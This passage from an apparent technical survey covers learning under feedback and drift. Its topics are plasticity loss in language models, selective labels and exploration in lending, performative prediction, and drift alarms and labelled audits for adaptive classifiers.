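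Language models provide a test at larger scale. They are classifiers in the sense that they choose the next token (piece of text) from a fixed vocabulary. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned.

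At first, earlier training usually helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The point at which this started followed the approximate rule

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model ten times larger therefore lasts only about seven times longer. The largest model had 314 million parameters, so the rule's prediction for a billion, 1.8 trillion tokens, is an extrapolation.

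Three small models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. This seems to conflict with Liu and Mou's results, but the switch to Vietnamese was abrupt. Training on a constant mixture may leave a model unprepared for an abrupt switch even if it could have adapted to a gradual one. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured inactive units, weight sizes and attention patterns, and found that none consistently tracked the decline.

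They compare their extrapolation with the results of *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a study of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. A version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after both were further trained to follow instructions, it did 2 to 3% worse on several tests. Springer and colleagues did not see this effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

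The timing roughly fits the extrapolation, but the mechanism may be different. Springer and colleagues found that longer training made models more sensitive to changes in their weights, so the same amount of further training destroyed more of what they had already learned. Loss of plasticity instead makes a model slow to change.

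## Lending models that affect the data they learn from

The networks in the previous section kept receiving new data, even if they could no longer learn well from it. A lending model may never receive the data that would correct it, because rejected applicants leave no repayment record. Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or the problem of selective labels. A lending model can also change outcomes. If it rates a borrower as risky, the lender may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. In both cases the labels are true, but the model helped determine which labels the lender gets.

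### An unlucky start and a temporary recession

Suppose a lender tries out a new group of customers, 90% of whom would repay, and stops lending to them if their observed repayment rate is below 80%. That cutoff makes sense if a repaid loan earns 25% of the amount lent and a default loses all of it, because the lender then breaks even at 80%.

A lender that checks once, after five loans, stops if at least two borrowers have defaulted, which happens to about 8% of lenders. A lender that waits until it has made 20 loans to check stops if at least five borrowers have defaulted, which happens to about 4%. If lenders instead check after every loan from the fifth onwards, about 28% have stopped by the twentieth, because one brief run of defaults is enough to make a lender stop.

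A lender that stops lending to the group gets no more data about it, so its record stays below 80% for good. Lenders that make the opposite mistake correct it. If only 70% of the group would repay, 53% of lenders would still see at least four repayments in the first five loans. They would keep lending and learn the true rate from later loans.

A long record doesn't protect a lender from drift. Suppose the lender judges the group by its last 20 loans, and a recession lowers the repayment rate to 60%. The observed rate over 20 recession loans falls below 80% about 95% of the time, so the lender sensibly stops lending to the group. When the true rate returns to 90%, the last 20 outcomes still come from the recession. Even a sliding window or a constant step size can't help until a new label arrives. A labelled audit of rejected applicants would reveal the recovery, but the lender can get those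 labels only by granting loans.

### The missing outcomes

The missing outcomes can far outnumber the known ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 2012 loan applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications. The default rate over all applications would be 2% if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and 89% if none would have. Extrapolating rejected applicants' outcomes from similar borrowers is risky, partly because LendingClub recorded credit scores and loan amounts differently for borrowers and rejected applicants.

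A lender can measure the gap by approving some applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 borrowers accepted in the normal way, 39% fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the 1,967 approved at random, 66% did. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in Monedo's data had defaulted, the rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been only 58%. So unless the data leave out many rejections, selection alone can't explain the difference, and the random sample must differ in some other way too.

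Kozodoi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew every outcome. A lender repeatedly accepted applicants, observed their repayments and retrained its model on the results. When the researchers tested the model on accepted applicants, its approvals had a default rate of about 1.4%. On a representative sample of new applicants, the rate was 21%.

Lenders can try to guess the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. In the version that Kozodoi and colleagues propose, a simple model labels the rejected applicants whose scores are most extreme, and the lender adds them to its training data. Like the Android malware detector's pseudo-labels, these labels can repeat the mistakes of the model that produced them. In the simulation, training on them recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by training only on accepted applicants.

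Kozodoi and colleagues had more success with evaluation. They test a model on accepted and rejected applicants together. For the rejected applicants, whose outcomes are unknown, they draw outcomes at random based on each person's estimated risk and average the results over many draws. This cut the typical error in the estimated default rate from 20 percentage points to 9.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a mathematical model of one-sided feedback, which the same authors developed in *Apple Tasting* (2000). The learner is like someone who sorts apples and can find out whether one is good only by tasting it. In each round, the learner sees an example, accepts or rejects it, and finds out the true label only if it accepts. Its score counts every mistake, including those it never discovers.

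Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans in 100 groups of 100, one group after another. In at most one group, everybody would repay, and everybody else would default. With full feedback, a lender could reject everybody until it learned that a rejected applicant would have repaid, making at most one mistake. With one-sided feedback, the lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes. Testing one applicant from every group could mean up to 100 bad loans, while skipping a group risks rejecting 100 good applicants. The lender may therefore make about 100 mistakes, the square root of the number of applicants.

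Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) proved in a later paper, also called *Apple Tasting*, that this is one of only three possible patterns when some rule available to the learner is always right. As the number of rounds T grows, the expected number of mistakes stays bounded, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T. The √T pattern does not occur with full feedback. It is still a good result, because the error rate falls towards zero as the stream gets longer.

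The learner has to explore by accepting some examples that it would otherwise reject. Helmbold and colleagues adapt an ordinary learner to do this by turning some of its rejections into acceptances at random, less often over time. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a method that doesn't need randomness. Its number of mistakes grows at most like √(L·T·log T), where L measures the complexity of the set of possible rules and T is the number of examples. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can choose the order of the examples, which lenders can rarely do.

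These guarantees assume that the right rule stays the same. Exploration that fades leaves the learner unable to follow drift, as a shrinking step size does. A lender that explores with probability 1/√t at application t makes about 200 exploratory loans in the first 10,000 applications. After a million applications, it makes only about 10 in the next 10,000, so it could take a long time to notice that a rejected group had become creditworthy again.

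### A bonus for uncertainty

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, analysed a greedy learner that accepts an example whenever its predicted value exceeds a cutoff and retrains on the examples it has accepted. They proved that the learner's losses can keep growing at a constant rate, even if it starts with a random sample of labelled data.

In their example, 10% of applicants share no features with the rest, so data on other applicants don't help the learner judge them. Suppose the initial sample includes 25 people from this group, the noise in each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and the group's true average is 0.2 above the cutoff. The average of the 25 outcomes has a standard error of 0.2, so there is a 16% chance that the learner puts the group below the cutoff and never accepts anyone from it again.

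Their remedy gives uncertain applicants a bonus. The learner accepts an applicant with features x if

prediction + ρ · √(xᵀA⁻¹x) > cutoff,

where the matrix A summarises the features of everyone whose outcome it knows and ρ sets the size of the bonus. For a group that shares no features with others, the bonus is ρ/√n after n loans. With ρ = 0.5 and a cutoff of 80%, a group with three repayments in five loans gets a bonus of 22 percentage points, which raises its 60% to 82%, so the lender continues. After 12 repayments in 20 loans the bonus is only 11 points, and the lender stops.

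Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, revealing labels only for the examples that a learner accepted. Each learner started with 5% of the data. For every wrong decision, they added the distance between the example's expected value and the cutoff to the learner's loss, so borderline mistakes added little. The table gives the total loss on two credit datasets, with a cutoff that half the examples exceed.

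| Method | German credit, linear | German credit, logistic | Australian credit, linear | Australian credit, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 14.7 | 35.7 | 3.7 | 21.9 |
| Greedy with random approvals | 14.1 | 33.6 | 3.8 | 21.9 |
| Same bonus for everyone | 10.5 | 23.2 | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| Bonus based on uncertainty | 9.6 | 20.3 | 2.7 | 20.4 |

In 40 comparisons across ten datasets, two kinds of model and two cutoffs, the uncertainty bonus had the lowest loss 33 times and did better than the greedy learner 37 times. But giving everyone the same bonus achieved most of the improvement on two datasets. Random approvals barely helped, probably because they go to hopeless applicants as often as to borderline ones. Jiang and colleagues also mention an earlier spam-filtering study by Sculley in which a greedy learner did better than Helmbold and colleagues' random method.

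The comparison somewhat favours the bonuses, because Jiang and colleagues tuned the bonus size on each dataset, while the greedy learner has nothing to tune. A lender couldn't do this tuning without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

The method also assumes that the true relation between features and outcomes is fixed. After 400 loans with a repayment rate of 60%, the bonus in the earlier example would be 2.5 points, but the lender would need a bonus of 20 points to resume lending. In the formula that Jiang and colleagues use, ρ increases over time, but far too slowly for the bonus to reach that level in practice. A lender that expects the relation to change would have to gradually give old loans less weight or keep exploring at a steady rate.

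### Who pays for exploration

Steady exploration can be cheap for the lender. Suppose it makes $1,000 loans, and each month it approves a random 5% of the 1,000 applicants from the rejected group. While the repayment rate is 60%, these 50 loans lose an average of $12,500 a month. Once the rate is back at 90%, there is a 99% chance that at least 80% of a month's exploratory loans will be repaid. The lender can then lend to the whole group and earn about $125,000 a month.

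*JUBILEE* (2026) also found that random decisions cost little in a simulation of debt collection. Making 8% of decisions at random lowered the expected score by 0.5% to 0.6%, or about $1.40 to $1.70 per decision. The simulation did not measure the effect on the cash the company would finally collect, so the true cost could differ.

A lender can limit its losses by exploring only near its usual cutoff. If it normally requires a credit score of, say, 650, it might approve a few applicants between 600 and 650 but none below 600. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes such limits on both how far and how often the lender explores. It finds that a lender that never explores can set its cutoff too high and lend to too few people from minority groups. Bounded exploration can correct this gradually, but people far below the cutoff have no chance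 of a loan until the lower limit moves.

The harm to borrowers is harder to estimate. In the simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a borrower's credit score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying raises the score on average, but 40% of such borrowers end up with a lower score than if the lender had rejected them. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) assumes that a default costs the lender money and leaves the borrower no better off. That assumption makes exploration look harmless to borrowers, but it is hard to reconcile with the damage a default usually does to someone's credit history.

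During the recession in the example, 20 of the 50 exploratory borrowers default each month, and the information from these loans mainly benefits the lender and later applicants. Refusing to explore also harms people, since 900 of the 1,000 applicants each month would repay after the recovery. The lender could bear more of the risk by making exploratory loans smaller or treating late payments more leniently.

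*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies the same problem in recruitment and gives loan approval as another example. It proposes contextual bandits, algorithms that choose some candidates partly to learn about them, but finds no reports of firms using them in hiring.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Exploration reveals outcomes that the lender would otherwise miss, but it doesn't stop a model from changing those outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. If L(θ; D) is the expected loss of model θ on data from D, then

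- a model θₛ is stable if it minimises L(θ; D(θₛ)) over all θ, and
- a model θₒ is optimal if it minimises L(θ; D(θ)) over all θ.

An engineer can check whether the current lending model is stable by comparing it with other models on data collected while it is in use. Finding the optimal model requires judging each candidate on the data it would itself produce, so the engineer has to either deploy it or know how people would respond to it.

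Retraining finds the best model for the data that the current model produced, deploys it and repeats the process. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ/β.

Here the sensitivity ε is the furthest the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

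If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a prediction of ½ or more makes the outcome 0, and a lower prediction makes it 1. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in practice, engineers stop retraining once the weights change by less than a chosen threshold. A model can pass this stability check without being optimal.

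### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. An input X is either −1 or +1, and the model predicts that the outcome Y will be 1 with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so raising the predicted probability also raises the actual one.

Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Retraining replaces θ with 0.1 + 0.3θ, so a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.143. But the expected squared error after deployment is

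¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The table compares the two models for X = +1. By symmetry, the losses are the same for X = −1.

| Model | Predicted chance of Y = 1 | Actual chance | Loss on its own data | Loss on the stable model's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, θ = 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.25 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 | 0.241 |

The stable model perfectly fits the data that its deployment produces, but the optimal model would have a lower loss if it were deployed instead. A labelled audit wouldn't reveal this, because the audit sample would come from the stable model's data, on which the optimal model does worse. Retraining reaches the same model from any starting point, so early data don't cause the problem.

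"Optimal" refers only to prediction error. If Y = 1 means default, the optimal model raises the default rate of the riskier group from 64.3% to 67.5%. It also overstates that group's risk, predicting 75%. Its loss is lower because it makes people's behaviour more predictable. A lender that cared about its borrowers might prefer the stable model.

Stable and optimal models are close when predictions have little influence. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models' parameters differ by at most 2Kε/γ, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When predictions have more influence, the gap can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where, for ε between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining converges to a model that maximises the loss after deployment.

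### When the starting point decides

When ε < γ/β, there can be no more than one stable point. Several can exist if the model's influence on the data is stronger or changes abruptly at a cutoff. Suppose a lender charges a high interest rate whenever it predicts a default risk of 20% or more, and borrowers default 10% of the time at the low rate and 30% of the time at the high rate. Predictions of 10% and 30% are both stable because each leads to the interest rate that makes it correct. An initial estimate below 20% leads to the 10% prediction, and any other estimate leads to the 30% prediction, so each stable point has its own basin of attraction.

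A little early bad luck can therefore have lasting effects. If the lender tests the low rate on ten borrowers, there is a 26% chance that two or more will default. If they do, the lender estimates the risk at 20% or higher and raises the rate. When it retrains on the new loans, it finds a default rate of 30%, which seems to justify the decision. Its later predictions are accurate on average, although two-thirds of the defaults would not have happened at the low rate.

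With selective labels, the starting model can also determine the final one, even if predictions don't influence outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which every applicant would repay a loan. Of these applicants, 90% have x = −1 and the rest have x = +1. The model has one parameter θ between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0.

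If θ starts at 0, the lender accepts everybody, and retraining leaves θ at 0. If θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only the smaller group, sees that all of them repay, and raises θ to B. It keeps rejecting 90% of applicants, and its records show no defaults. The model is unrealistically simple, since it can't rate both groups as good risks, but it shows how a bad policy can still produce a perfect repayment record.

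Stable models can also be hard to find when performative effects are strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) examines whether the difficulty comes only from retraining or from the problem itself. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable model may not exist, or finding one may be computationally intractable. The paper instead gives guarantees for mixtures of models.

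*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies several organisations that retrain at the same time on data they all influence. Suppose two lenders each retrain as in the coin example, but each lender's outcomes also depend on the other's model with a strength of 0.8. Either lender would settle if the other kept its model fixed, because its influence on its own outcomes is only 0.3. If both retrain together from the same starting point, their distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.1 each round.

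### Tests with real and simulated data

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records for 18,357 people, with simulated borrower responses. Borrowers could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky, but these changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers could change the features only slightly, and failed to settle when they could change them a lot. A version that took one gradient step per round also converged when the changes were small, even though none of the settings met the theoretical condition that guarantees its convergence.

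Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses data from the German public employment service, where a person with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment is more likely to get training and may therefore find work sooner. The paper derives limits on how much a model's error can grow when people respond to its predictions.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes interventions to test whether predictions are changing outcomes. It also cites earlier work in which people relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and retraining on the resulting data raised the false-positive rate.

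In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that retraining on data from earlier models as well as the current one converges for a broader class of problems. It was also faster in their experiments. But when Valdrighi and colleagues tried it in a lending simulation with selective labels, it did almost exactly as well as retraining only on current borrowers. The older data also came only from people whom a model had accepted.

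Valdrighi and colleagues' own method assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. In their simulation, a difference of one unit between applicants could change the repayment probability by at most 15 percentage points. If accepted applicants repay 60% of the time, rejected applicants two units away must repay between 30% and 90% of the time. The method trains on a pessimistic estimate of the loss within these ranges, which narrow as the lender accepts more kinds of applicant.

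They retrained each method 400 times, with 100,000 simulated applicants per round. Their method came closest to the stable model that a lender with every label would reach. It stayed accurate when they overstated or understated the limit of 0.15 by half. However, a lender that accepts only applicants above a cutoff can't learn this limit from its own loans. In a further test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the limit from a small group of applicants whom the lender accepted at random.

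## Monitoring an adaptive classifier: drift alarms and labelled audits

An operator can attach a drift alarm to the classifier to catch these failures. A drift alarm works well if the classifier never changes, but a classifier that keeps learning reacts to the same errors as the alarm and may correct itself before the alarm goes off.

### How a cumulative alarm adds up errors

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total S of errors beyond the usual number. After each prediction, the total becomes

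Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ),

where eₜ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, p₀ is the usual error rate and δ is a small allowance. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold λ. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long good record doesn't hide a later rise in errors.

Suppose the usual error rate p₀ is 5% and δ is 0.01. Each error adds 0.94 to the total and each correct answer subtracts 0.06. If the error rate jumps to 38%, the total rises by an average of 0.32 per prediction and reaches a threshold λ of 50 after about 156 predictions. In general the wait is about λ/(Δe − δ), where Δe is the jump in the error rate, so larger jumps should trigger the alarm sooner. The Page–Hinkley test works similarly, but the version in River, a popular software package, compares errors with their running average instead of a fixed p₀.

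### A forest that updates and replaces its trees

An adaptive random forest is a group of decision trees that vote. Each tree passes an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which stores counts of the labels of earlier examples that reached it. Each tree counts every new example a random number of times, six on average, so that the trees differ.

Every new label changes the tallies in the forest's leaves, which can gradually change what the leaves predict. The forest can also replace whole trees. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector, which keeps a window of recent errors and checks whether the error rate differs significantly between the older and newer parts. When ADWIN gives a warning, the forest starts training a new tree in the background, and when ADWIN confirms the drift, the new tree replaces the old one.

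### The race between adaptation and alarm

Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, attached a CUSUM alarm to a forest of ten trees. Each input in their artificial stream is a pair of numbers from a standard normal distribution. The label is positive if the sum of the two exceeds 0, until the drift suddenly raises this cutoff to b. A classifier that keeps the old rule then gets every input with a sum between 0 and b wrong, so its error rate jumps by

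Δe = Φ(b/√2) − ½.

For example, a cutoff of 1.35 gives a jump of 0.33. With a jump of that size and a threshold of 50, the alarm missed the drift in all 100 runs.

To find out why, Minato and colleagues replayed the streams with parts of the forest's adaptation switched off. The alarm caught 18 of 100 drifts when the forest could make only its first tree swap, and 49 when it could make no swaps. But leaf updates accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, while the first swap accounted for 0.71% and later swaps for 0.56%.

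Over 4,000 predictions, a forest that didn't adapt at all would make about 1,320 extra errors. The first swap avoids 0.71% of these, or about nine. That is enough to prevent the alarm if the total would otherwise have just passed 50.

Minato and colleagues also derived a condition for a miss. Suppose the forest recovers after W predictions and the total stands at s₀ when the drift begins. The total then stays below the threshold throughout the recovery, with probability at least 1 − ε, if

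λ ≥ s₀ + (Δe − δ)W + √((W/2) · ln(W/ε)).

The second term is the average growth of the total before the forest recovers, and the third allows for chance. If a jump of 0.33 lasts for 90 predictions and s₀ is 0, the second term is 28.8 and the third, for ε = 0.05, is 18.4. They add up to 47.2, so an alarm with a threshold of 50 misses the drift at least 95% of the time.

With the threshold lowered to 25, the alarm missed every drift with a jump below 0.11 and only 8% of those near 0.33, but 96% of those at 0.50. CUSUM's highest total averaged about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, but only 19 for the largest jump, because the forest recovered from it so quickly. This contradicts the usual expectation that larger changes are easier to detect.

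Class imbalance, as well as the size of the jump, may explain the fast recovery. To produce a jump of 0.50, the cutoff has to move to about 4, which makes 99.8% of the labels negative. The forest can then recover by learning an easy rule: give almost every input the same answer. An experiment that varied the size of the jump while keeping the two classes balanced would separate these explanations.

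A threshold of 8 reliably detected drifts with jumps above 0.15, but caused far too many false alarms once the stream contained noise. A threshold of about 22 was the best compromise for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40. For jumps below 0.12, no threshold could detect the drift reliably and still keep false alarms within the chosen limit.

The forest in these experiments was not locked in. Its accuracy recovered to about 98.5% after the largest jump, and a labelled audit at that point would have found little wrong. The alarm missed a real change, which an operator might want to know about for other reasons, such as investigating a new type of fraud. But the operator could not tell from the lack of an alarm whether the forest had found a good solution, since there would also have been no alarm if nothing had changed.

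Minato and colleagues restored the alarm by using a forest without internal drift detectors. With a threshold of 25, a Page–Hinkley alarm detected every drift with a jump of at least 0.25. After the largest jump, however, this forest was only about 74.5% accurate. For most purposes, it would be a mistake to accept a 24-point loss of accuracy so that an alarm can detect it. They also suggest letting the external alarm control when the forest adapts, but have not tested this.

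### Alarms that compare two windows

ADWIN can also serve as the external alarm. It compares error rates in two parts of a window rather than accumulating a total, so a short burst of errors can trigger it. By default, River checks an external ADWIN only once every 32 predictions, while the detectors inside the forest check after every one. With these settings, the external alarm missed more than half of the drifts with jumps above 0.35. When both checked after every prediction, it missed fewer than 5% of drifts with jumps above 0.30. The external alarm then has an advantage over the internal ones because the whole forest's errors are less noisy than a single tree's.

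The difference was even clearer on simulated financial data. With the forest, ADWIN detected 1,063 of 1,080 drifts and the Page–Hinkley test detected none, though it detected 932 when it monitored a single ordinary tree.

ADWIN did much worse on INSECTS, a set of sensor recordings in which the classifier makes many errors even without drift. On a stream with one gradual change, its F-measure was 0.06. The Page–Hinkley test raised 86 alarms with the forest and 7 with a single tree. Minato and colleagues explain that noise makes the forest replace trees unnecessarily, and the new, poorly trained trees cause bursts of errors that look like drift.

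Comparisons of drift alarms often measure how well the retrained classifier performs rather than the accuracy of the alarms themselves. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) tested 15 methods on six artificial streams and two real ones, retraining a naive Bayes classifier or a decision tree after each alarm. They scored each method by the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Among five methods based on control charts, a group that includes relatives of CUSUM, FTDD did best on sudden drifts but worst on the real streams. EWMA and EDDM were the most consistent.

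Khan and Sadaoui's results are useful for choosing a combination of alarm and classifier, but they don't show which alarm detects drift best. One of the two real streams is Elec2, where false alarms can raise accuracy. The artificial streams have drifts at known positions, so Khan and Sadaoui could have counted missed drifts and false alarms directly, as Bifet suggested. EDDM, one of the most consistent methods in their results, detected none of the 1,080 financial drifts when Minato and colleagues used it to monitor an adaptive forest.

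### When the error changes but the best classifier does not

Even an alarm that detects every change in the error rate can mislead an operator about whether to retrain. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) examines when a change in test-then-train error means that a different classifier would now be better.

Suppose a classifier has found the correct boundary, but 5% of labels are wrong at random. If the share of wrong labels rises to 20%, its measured error also rises to 20%, although no other classifier would do better. Retraining would not reduce this error and would throw away good data.

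The opposite case, in which the alarm misses real drift, is more worrying. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong at first. Then the labels become perfectly reliable, but at the same time the true boundary moves so that the old one misclassifies 20% of inputs. The classifier's measured error is 20% before and after the drift, so the alarm doesn't go off, even though retraining could bring the error down to zero.

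Hinder and colleagues proved that if the lowest achievable error stays the same, the error of a well-trained classifier rises exactly when retraining would help. If the lowest achievable error changes, an alarm based on the classifier's error can sound when retraining would not help, or fail to sound when it would.

The proof also assumes a learning method that gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as it receives more data. A locked-in learner doesn't do this, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and retraining it in the same way may not help.

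Their results also clarify the disagreement over virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Virtual drift can't change which classifier is best for a flexible method such as a decision tree, because one tree can be right everywhere. But a linear classifier may be right about only some inputs, so the best one can depend on the mix. Suppose the label is positive when two numbers have the same sign. While the first number is always negative, a linear classifier can be perfect by predicting positive whenever the second is negative. If the first number then becomes always positive, that classifier is wrong about every input, although the relation between input and label hasn't changed.

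In experiments on 11 datasets with eight types of classifier, virtual drift lowered accuracy in almost every case, including for decision trees. Even a tree that could classify every region correctly must first be trained on examples from the new region.

### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Because labels are expensive, operators would like to estimate accuracy from the inputs and the classifier's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible in general. Even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs, an operator can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if assumptions about the drift determine the new relation between input and label. Knowing that relation would also be enough to identify the best classifier.

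Suppose half of all messages are spam. Links appear in 90% of spam and 30% of legitimate messages, and a filter flags every message with a link. It is wrong 20% of the time. Later the share of messages with links falls from 60% to 36%. The filter's new error rate depends on the reason:

| Reason for the change | New error rate |
|---|---|
| Spam has fallen to 10% of messages, but each kind of message looks the same as before | 28% |
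| People send fewer links, but a message with or without one is as likely to be spam as before | 17% |
| The relation between links and spam has changed in an unknown way | Anything from 0% to 100% |

The filter sees the same inputs in every case, so no calculation on those inputs can tell the cases apart.

Cao (2026) gives a real example in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*. A model that predicts income had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

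Error estimates can still be useful under suitable assumptions. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses old labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of examples below it equals the classifier's error rate. The estimated error on new data is the share of inputs below that same threshold. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across many kinds of shift.

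However, the method assumes that the classifier doesn't change. If test-time adaptation collapses and pushes every prediction above the old threshold, the estimated error is zero.

### A labelled audit of 50 examples

A labelled audit needs no assumption about how the data have drifted, and even a small audit can reveal a large problem. For example, an operator could audit 50 inputs and raise an alarm if the classifier gets at least six wrong.

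| True error rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 95% |

An audit of 50 labels can distinguish a classifier with a 5% error rate from one with 20%, but often misses a doubling from 5% to 10%. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on the size of the stream, so 50 are as informative about ten million inputs as about ten thousand.

The audit sample has to be random, so in lending it has to include some applicants the classifier would reject. Relying on errors that customers report would miss the mistakes nobody noticed.

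Rare classes are harder to audit. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a classifier that misses all of them has an error rate of only 1%, and a random sample of 50 payments has a 61% chance of containing no fraud. An operator could instead sample flagged and unflagged payments separately, but finding the missed fraud would still take many labels.

### Repeating the audit

One audit has a 4% chance of a false alarm when the classifier's error rate is 5%. If the operator repeats the audit every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 87%. Raising the alarm threshold from six errors to nine lowers the yearly chance to 4%, but a single audit then misses a 20% error rate 31% of the time.

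This correction also requires the operator to decide in advance how many audits to run. In practice, operators check results as they arrive and label more examples if something seems wrong. Each extra check raises the probability of a false alarm. A sequential test limits that probability however often the operator checks.

Cao uses one such test, which works like a series of bets. The operator starts with a stake of 1 unit and bets that the error rate is above 5%. Each error multiplies the stake by 4, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.842. If the error rate is 5%, these bets are fair, because 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1. The stake therefore has at most a 1 in 25 chance of ever reaching 25. If the error rate is 20%, the stake reaches 25 after an average of 23 to 33 labels.

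During a long run of good performance, the stake shrinks towards zero, so it takes a long time to grow after a drift. The operator can solve this by raising the stake to 1 before any bet where it has fallen below 1. This turns the test into a form of CUSUM, because keeping a product at or above 1 keeps its logarithm at or above 0. The guarantee becomes weaker, as the chance of a false alarm within m labels is now at most m/A, where A is the alarm level.

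For weekly audits of 50 examples, or 2,600 labels a year, an alarm level of 65,000 keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 4%. If the error rate rises to 20%, the alarm goes off after at most about 89 labels on average, or less than two weeks of audits. The operator can spread each audit's labels over the week or stop an audit halfway through.

Such alarms respond only to increases in error. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related test whose expected delay shortens as the increase in error grows. That result applies to a fixed model, so it doesn't contradict the blind spot in adaptive forests.

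Cao also calculated how much a small labelling budget delays detection. If an operator labels one input in every 100, a change that comes just after a label goes unobserved for 99 inputs. Cao proved that no rule based only on past labels can avoid a delay of this order. For a share b of labelled inputs and an alarm level A, the worst-case delay is, approximately, at least

(ln A)/h + 1/b,

where h measures how different the new error rate is from the highest acceptable one. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence, and the second is the wait for the next label.

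Unlabelled inputs can shorten this wait. Cao's monitor requests more labels when the inputs look unusual, but decides whether to raise an alarm from the labels alone. A harmless shift in the inputs therefore can't cause an alarm by itself, but in the experiments it made the monitor request almost every label. A drift that leaves the inputs unchanged won't trigger extra labelling, so the monitor also needs a regular supply of labels.

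### Monitoring during test-time adaptation

A classifier in test-time adaptation usually gets no new labels. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) adapted sequential testing to this case. They started from a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses labels. This test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the classifier's average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on its error before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues showed that the guarantee against false alarms still holds when the classifier changes after every batch, provided the examples are independent.

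Their version without labels flags each prediction whose confidence is below a threshold. The true error rate always equals

share flagged − share flagged but correct + share unflagged but wrong.

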